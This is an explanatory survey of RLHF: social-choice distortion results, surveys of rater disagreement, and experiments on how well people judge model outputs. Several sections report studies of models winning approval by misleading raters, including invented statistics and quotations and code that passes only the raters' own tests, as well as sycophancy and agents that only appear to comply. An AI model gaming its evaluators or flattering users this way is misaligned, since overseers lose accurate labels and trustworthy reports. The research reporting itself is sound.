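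Taken to its limit, this construction shows that when each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.34 when s is 4.6. With more comparisons per rater, the same limit applies to any rule that gives little or no weight to a response that loses to every other.

Without the KL penalty, RLHF is the Borda count, which falls short of this standard. For large s, its distortion is at least about s, roughly twice the minimum. Its distortion never exceeds the square of the minimum, so it is at most 5.5 when s is 4.6. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

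### The KL penalty and Nash learning

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It uses the win rates directly instead of first reducing them to scores. Training aims for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example with A, B and C, that policy always gives A, which beats both B and C. If majorities instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy picks among the three at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other policy wins more than half the time against it.

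The guarantee holds because the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a policy with much lower average utility could not win that often, and calculating how much lower it could be gives the formula above.

Nash learning and RLHF differ most when the policy has to stay near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues analysed a fixed limit on KL divergence and showed that the usual KL penalty has the same effect as some such limit. Under this limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy the limit allows, while the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s.

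For example, suppose s is again 4.6 and 96% of the population values response Z at 1, Y at 0.22 and X at 0. The other 4% values X at 1 and both Y and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, so raters hardly ever compare X with Y directly. X beats Z in 4.9% of the comparisons between them and Y beats Z in 4.6%, so the reward model scores X slightly above Y, even though raters would choose Y over X 70% of the time. Without a KL limit, the policy would move to Z, the best response. But if the starting model almost never produces Z, the limit leaves a choice between X and Y. The policy moves to X, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for Y.

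The fault comes from the mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the starting model writes. Developers can reduce that mismatch by collecting fresh comparisons from their latest model. Gölz and colleagues did not settle how badly RLHF can do when the two match exactly, but they showed that its distortion has no upper limit if some pairs of responses come up together more often than chance. They noted that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to its votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Haghtalab and three other researchers have since returned to the subject in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026), whose title suggests a milder verdict.

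Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't always give a better result. In the three-response example, it gives everyone A, although B has the higher average for almost any value assigned to a second choice. In the example from Casper and colleagues, it gives the response worth 1 instead of the one worth 4. The worst-case guarantee doesn't cover that example, because its raters always give the same answer to the same comparison. Near-copies of a response can still change which responses Nash learning chooses.

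### Ways around the theorems

Real preferences may be easier to merge than the worst cases the theorems allow. If people differ only in how warm they want replies to be, and like a reply less the further it is from their own ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The reply closest to the median person's ideal then beats every other in a majority vote. People may also largely agree on some subjects, such as basic safety, which would leave little to merge. Only measuring how much people actually disagree can show how much the problems the theorems describe arise in practice.

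Better data can get around other results. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Each wins half the votes and both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. For some linear models of preference, two comparisons from each person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how the different types of people are distributed. A developer could then pursue average utility, equality or some other goal. Most raters already judge many pairs, so this would take little extra work, but the developer has to record which answers came from the same person. The time a rater takes to answer may also reveal strength of preference.

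Asking for numerical ratings would measure the strength of preferences more directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to ratings recovers the average utility, but warn that this gives great influence to people with the most extreme views. Raters also use scales inconsistently and find scoring harder than choosing.

Developers could also avoid combining all the raters' preferences into a single score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of reward models, weighted so that the share favoring each answer matches the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier example, two reward models weighted 51% and 49% would reproduce every comparison exactly. An average squared error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε reward models, regardless of the number of raters. Finding a perfect match is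 computationally hard, even for a single prompt with complete data. The reward models also need not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many different populations would produce the same comparisons. The developer still has to decide whether to show users several answers, let them choose a reward model, or pick one at random.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, treat social choice theory as a design tool. No rule has every desirable property, so developers can decide which properties matter most for a given use and choose a rule to suit. For example, a company might accept a bland compromise on tone but insist on respecting unanimous judgements about safety.

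The available designs are not yet ready for practical use. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig stress in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many responses and changes as the data come in. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work connecting methods such as Nash learning and MaxMin-RLHF to social choice is still in preprint and not yet settled practice.

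## What surveys show about who disagrees and about what

Early RLHF projects give only a rough idea of how much people disagree, because they used small teams and usually one rater per pair of responses.

### Early raters and their agreement rates

Casper and colleagues collected the agreement rates from OpenAI's summarization project, InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of comparisons, against the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

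The raters did not resemble any country's public. About half of the InstructGPT raters OpenAI reported on were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic's initial pool was 82% white and the group it hired was 68% white, though that group seems to have been closer to the general population in other respects, such as sex. OpenAI also chose raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, which would tend to raise the agreement rate and narrow the range of opinion.

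An agreement rate mixes carelessness with real differences. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. Perhaps everyone has the same preferences, but each rater picks the wrong response 18% of the time:

0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70.

If two raters agree on about 70% of pairs, they could share the same preferences but each choose the wrong response 18% of the time. Raters may instead make no mistakes, with 82% preferring one response in each pair and 18% preferring the other. Or they may agree completely on 40% of pairs and choose at random on the rest because they have no real preference. Asking the same people again would help separate carelessness from real disagreement, because careless raters would contradict themselves on about 30% of pairs, while raters with firm views never would.

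In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to vague requests or to the style of the responses, so carelessness is probably not the main cause. If the panicking speaker doesn't say whether they want comfort or advice, for example, raters have to guess. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends treating disagreement as noise when clearer instructions or fewer mistakes would remove it, and as information when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs. The causes can also combine, because different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence in consistently different ways (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026).

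Labels can reflect mistakes or values, but some are "non-attitudes", survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no real opinion but want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who has to choose between two routine greetings may give one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that such answers change over time and don't predict behaviour, but accepts that many RLHF labels probably reflect stable preferences, especially where one response is clearly better.

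### What most people agree on

Later surveys reached far more people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people about themselves and their preferences, then had them talk to chatbots and score the replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public in five countries, then hired annotators to build a preference dataset called Community Alignment. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's rankings of responses with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

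| Survey or dataset | People | Where | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored each reply from 1 to 100 |
| Five-country survey (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts |
| Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) | 3,603 | The same five countries | Picked one of four responses at each turn of a chat, for 233,319 comparisons in all |
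| Model Spec survey (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 value-laden prompts |

People largely agree that a model should be accurate, well written and helpful. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, and factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. They agreed much less about whether a model should be aligned with their values. Those ratings averaged 54 and were spread widely on both sides.

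The same 1,500 people also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and safety at 21%.

These percentages make people look more divided than they are. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention accuracy may have taken it for granted. The number of people who opposed a value is a better sign of conflict. Nobody asked for a less truthful or less useful AI, and only four people objected to politeness, while 331 asked for it.

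But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular facts or every side of an argument. Many wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure. A model that reports expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and look biased to others.

OpenAI's survey also found broad agreement. Participants ranked responses that an OpenAI reasoning model had also ranked using the Model Spec, and they agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is a strong result because OpenAI chose prompts on which the ideal behaviour was debatable. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty.

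That doesn't mean the participants agreed with one another 80% of the time. If every choice split them 80 to 20 and the model always matched the majority, two participants picked at random would agree on 68% of choices (0.8² + 0.2²), about as often as the early raters did. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

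### Where people disagree

Zhang, Milli and colleagues designed their survey to bring out differences in values. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each came with four responses: two that leaned toward opposite values, one that was balanced, and the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal autonomy.

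In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Values therefore vary within each country, but the results don't show two separate camps. The exact spread is less certain because each person saw only about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, so someone who chose at random would usually land near the middle but sometimes well away from it.

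People also disagree about how an AI should behave. In the PRISM answers, 131 people wanted an AI that seems human, 76 did not, and 22 had mixed feelings. One person thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way", while others found the idea creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. On restrictions meant to prevent harm, 106 people were in favour, 38 against and 18 undecided. Opponents often called the restrictions censorship. One participant was frustrated that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

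OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Model Spec in much the same area: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The two surveys used different people and methods, so the limits of acceptable speech are probably a real point of conflict. Both also suggest that people disagree about fewer things than talk of a "diverse society" might imply.

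Many preferences are conditional. People wrote that an AI should not sound human unless asked, or should avoid harsh language unless the user requests it. A single comparison cannot record such a condition, so raters who all want formality by default and slang on request may appear to disagree because they had different situations in mind.

Demographic groups differ, but not dramatically. In exploratory results, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that men were about 13 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness and care, and people with postgraduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. In PRISM, people from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects, and people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers.

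Kirk and colleagues also asked whether one model could satisfy everyone. The most popular model in their US sample had a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when it appeared beside three other models picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. The other 55% of first choices don't necessarily reflect conflicting values, because a model may answer some questions better than others, and someone with stable values would then choose different models on different prompts.

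Their results show that the choice of raters matters. When 100 US men chose the model, the US sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when 100 representative people chose. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction in the whole sample appeared to rise, but non-white participants were worse off.

### How far models are from public opinion

In 2023, two groups of researchers gave language models questions from opinion polls and compared the answers with the public's. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to compare models with demographic groups in the US, and Esin Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA to compare them with national populations. Casper and colleagues summarize the US results as showing that models trained with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views. They also cite evidence that political bias had grown after RLHF, but say the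 exact cause was unclear.

A model can match a population's average opinion while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other support a proposal. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct overall support of 50%.

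Poll questions are also an odd way to test a chatbot, because its choice can change with the order of the answer options and few users ask it to pick from a list. Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoided this by collecting open-ended answers to the 60 prompts from 21 models. They then used GPT-4o to classify which values each answer leaned toward. On responses with known labels, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

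In English, almost all the models' answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned toward traditional and survival values. The main analysis left out every case in which a person preferred the default Llama response, so it gives little evidence of how many people were content with a model's usual responses.

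This uniformity makes disagreement hard to detect in ordinary preference data, because raters can only choose between the responses they see. When the researchers drew four ordinary responses from a model, the set included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Asking one model to write four responses with "diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment used that method and had at least ten people judge responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers measure disagreement directly.

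### Conflicts between feedback datasets

Developers often combine several public datasets when they train a model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven of them to find out what raters had rewarded. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. They then trained a small neural network to describe the differences between paired responses using 32 recurring features, and had a language model name each one. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

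The datasets conflict most clearly over refusals. In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. On tone, Reddit users rewarded slang and jokes, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena votes, unlike those in other datasets, showed no apparent preference for politeness and almost none for less harmful answers.

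But datasets can conflict even when the people who labeled them agree. In the part of HH-RLHF where raters had to pick the more harmful response, even someone who would have liked a direct answer had to mark it as harmful. Chatbot Arena's visitors brought their own requests and presumably wanted them fulfilled. The same person might label a refusal differently in the two settings, and a reward model trained on both datasets would receive only the contradictory labels.

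How much people prefer agreeable answers also depends on the setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests the common explanation that models flatter users because raters reward it. In Chatbot Arena, more agreeable answers had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points overall, with 7.8 points on low-stakes questions and 16.3 on high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, the advantage fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose, and in Community Alignment it stayed below 2 points. Raters sometimes reward flattery, but these figures don't support the idea that people generally prefer it.

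Style affects choices even when values are not involved. In Chatbot Arena, responses with headings, lists and bold text had a 19-point higher chance of winning. In PRISM, participants disliked definitive opinions on contested topics, but they disliked refusals to give any opinion even more. They seem to have wanted substantive answers in a neutral tone. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a particular feature caused people's choices.

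### What surveys cannot measure

People may not choose what they say they want. Before talking to a model, PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality. Afterwards, they rated how much the same qualities explained their choices, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the model or the design of the task may explain the gap.

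Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations for factual errors. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most errors. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people can sincerely value truth and still reward a model for inaccurate answers.

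Short surveys also give people little chance to think through consequences. OpenAI's participants ranked the responses to one prompt at a time, without weighing principles against each other, such as freer access to erotica against children's safety. OpenAI then turned their rankings and explanations into proposed rules, but did not ask them whether the rules matched what they had meant. Some participants might have changed their minds after discussing the question together.

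The exact percentages for each value could shift if someone else sorted the PRISM answers. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of them by value, the two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Samples of online workers also differ from the general population. PRISM recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and its sample leans white, Western and educated despite including people from many countries. It tried to match census figures only for its UK and US groups, and only on age, sex and ethnicity. OpenAI's participants all had to read English. The five-country survey has the strongest sample, because the polling company YouGov also balanced it by education and region and let people answer in local languages, but it covers only those countries and prompts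 the researchers chose.

### Whether models should follow preferences at all

People who favour pluralistic alignment think a model should respect differences in values instead of averaging them. Wu and Bodhwani describe three versions of this goal. A model could present the range of views people support, adopt a perspective someone specifies, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that choosing principles for AI is a political problem, so the process should be democratic and fair.

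Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that many widespread values do serious harm. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and surveys in which 68% of Europeans say that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They argue that a model that adapted to such attitudes would help sustain them.

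One proposal is a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. A model should aim to be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above that minimum, variety is welcome, including differences in substance. Career advice, for instance, should take account of how much a person's culture values family over individual ambition.

Both sides accept some limits, and they disagree mainly over how to set them and how much they should rule out. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some feedback is illegitimate, because people can want things that harm themselves or others. OpenAI consulted the public but rejected some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralists accept limits.

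The surveys give Kazeev and Phan considerable support on accuracy and honesty, because these are the qualities people most consistently say they want. Their claim that people reward agreement over correction is harder to defend as a general rule, because the effect was near zero in Community Alignment.

Their standard is weakest on the moral questions that motivate it. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity, so obeying local law would not exclude the attitudes they object to. They reply that the rule of law means applying rules predictably and evenly, not accepting every statute. But they also say that people can legitimately disagree about a value when no external test settles it, and they give gender roles as an example. Taken literally, this would let a model adapt to local views on gender roles, including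 some that they clearly want to rule out. Excluding those views would require adding a moral judgement to the standard, and people would disagree about that judgement too.

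## Experiments on how well people judge model outputs

Several teams of researchers have tested raters on tasks where the truth was known, for instance by planting a bug in a program and checking whether the rater found it. Surveys can't show whether a rater is right, because most of their questions have no agreed answer. The experiments help show whether a laboratory could get good enough labels by spending more on them.

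Adding raters improves accuracy when their mistakes are random. If five raters are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if an answer is wrong in a way that fools 60% of people, it fools a majority of five raters 68% of the time, and a majority of a larger panel even more often.

### Errors that raters miss

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked OpenAI's raters to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had planted a hard-to-spot flaw and recorded it. Other raters, who had no time limit, found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. However, the texts were several pages long, and the researchers had told raters to read only as much as they needed.

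A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Tone requested | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
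|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% of responses |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers caught only about a fifth of the faulty responses written in the ordinary tone and fewer than a tenth of the authoritative ones, even if every error they reported was real. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so the difference between the error rates they found, 20.3% and 24.6%, could be due to chance. The gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' is too wide for chance to explain.

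The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up but had little incentive to. They earned £0.60 for checking two responses for seven kinds of error. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on the pair. Separate groups rated overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a positive correlation of 0.68. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's quality score much more than a factual error did.

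### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters reward it. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision. For each one, they produced two replies to a user who believed it, one explaining the mistake and one agreeing with the user. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as possible, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

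Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, one truthful and one agreeing with a misconception, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest group of misconceptions, it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. When the truthful reply said only that the claim seemed wrong, without explaining why, the reward model preferred the false reply for 95% of all misconceptions.

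Few chatbots give replies this deceptive, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often raters choose falsehoods in ordinary work. But the crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else, and people who hold the mistaken belief themselves might like the agreeable reply more.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. The researchers also got the Claude 2 reward model to favour truthful responses more often by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation. Some of the reward model's errors therefore came from how developers used it and could be reduced without better raters.

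Raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before Anthropic began training it with reinforcement learning, though some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, while every version with further training, which includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, sometimes did. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers studying sycophancy do not measure how people perceive the answers, so some of what they count as flattery may not strike users that way.

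### Training a model to win approval

These experiments used fixed responses, but a model in training can learn to exploit its raters' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small open models that had already learned from examples. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate raters in a pilot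 study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The researchers then asked people to judge answers the model gave before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. The reading evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one, or $30 to $60 an hour.

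| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Rater mistakes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

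The models' true accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, the raters did worse than chance. The raters were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on the earlier ones.

Raters' feedback suggests how the models misled them. On reading questions, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that supported its answer, and contradicted itself less often than before training. On programming tasks, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, and the model had effectively learned to write programs that passed them. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

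A little arithmetic explains why approval can rise without accuracy:

approval = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted).

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 65%. The model could raise approval to 75% by becoming accurate 70% of the time, or by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that raters accept 60% of them. A reward based on approval is the same in both cases, so training favours whichever change is easier to learn. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than after approval-based training.

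### A failed replication

The reading experiment made accuracy almost impossible to learn. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that text. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right, which left the model almost no way to raise its score except by being persuasive.

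Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy could not improve much, but may not fully explain why it fell in the original experiment.

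The original team replied that real raters also lack the time to check long documents. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the reward model's information, but not for hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

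The replication covered one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. The original ratings still show that people accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing, but they are poor evidence that normal RLHF produces such a model. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether those mistakes had also become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real in principle and has appeared in products trained on users' reactions, such as the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

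### More time and more skill

Time pressure probably explains much of the failure on the reading task. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,750 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, five times as long as the raters had. The correct answers in that dataset came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. Spending more on raters could therefore have improved the judgements on this task.

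It might not have helped as much with code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of 50 minutes per example. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then by the difficulty of the bugs. The researchers had no doubt that some people could beat the models of the time, but finding and paying such people for every comparison would cost much more than using ordinary contractors.

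The choice of tasks may exaggerate how badly raters do, because researchers often planted errors meant to be hard to find. But experiments with known answers also leave out questions that nobody can settle, where raters have even less evidence to judge by.

### Model-written critiques

A laboratory can give its existing raters help from a model instead of hiring better ones. Saunders and colleagues showed raters eight model-written criticisms of each summary. When a summary contained a planted flaw, raters found it 45% of the time with this help and 27% without it, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed. They found something wrong in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticize their own work improved faster. Even so, large models seemed able to detect flaws that they did not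 state.

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written programs and then judged critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors.

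The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training responses that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person read the response and the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater did so for 6% of responses. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% figure covers only responses in which it had reported a problem, and some people may have believed a mistaken critique. Still, a critic can help a laboratory choose which labels to review when it can't review them all.

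The critics reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

A critic model's mistakes can push every rater toward the same wrong answer, so they would not average out as random errors do. McAleese and colleagues warned that such consistent biases could make RLHF worse. They did not test whether a model trained on judgements made with a critic's help writes better code, because that would have been too expensive. The programs they studied were also short, unlike the large projects that coding agents work on.

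### Judging models that know more than the rater

By 2024, McAleese and colleagues thought that typical people could not consistently evaluate language model output without help. Models have improved greatly since then, and on many technical tasks they now outperform most people a laboratory could hire. Raters therefore see fewer wrong answers, and those that remain are harder to recognize.

If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer misjudges 5% of them. A careful rater who catches half of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones misjudges 7.25%. Accepting everything is more accurate, but the labels it produces are useless for training because they are all the same.

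Advice from a second AI system creates a similar problem, because the rater has to decide when to overrule it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with help from an AI that was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Giving them meaningful help proved difficult. Researchers are still working out what raters should see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, reports experiments where separate groups of raters checked facts using eight different selections from an AI's analysis.

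Agents make judging harder because a rater may see only an agent's account of its work. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell whether the AI had followed instructions about how to do a task or only appeared to. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 responses that had complied. The study was small and deliberately difficult, so it is weak evidence of how trained reviewers would do with better information. But if the text doesn't reveal what an agent did, giving raters more time to read it won't help much. They would need records of the agent's actions or a way to test the result.

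## Training runs with more human labels, or with model labels instead

To deal with raters' mistakes, researchers have tried buying more human labels, in the hope that the errors average out, and having a model do the judging instead. More human labels improve a reward model, but each further gain takes many times more data than the last. Model labels cost far less and worked about as well as ordinary raters' labels in the best-known direct comparison, but people still have to decide what the judging model should look for.

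### How over-optimization grows

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of a model's responses at many points, which would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters. They treated the scores of a reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, and tracked the original model's score while optimizing against the smaller ones.

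They optimized in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Picking from more responses takes the output further from what the policy usually writes: the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score closely followed these curves:

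best-of-n selection: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how fast true quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

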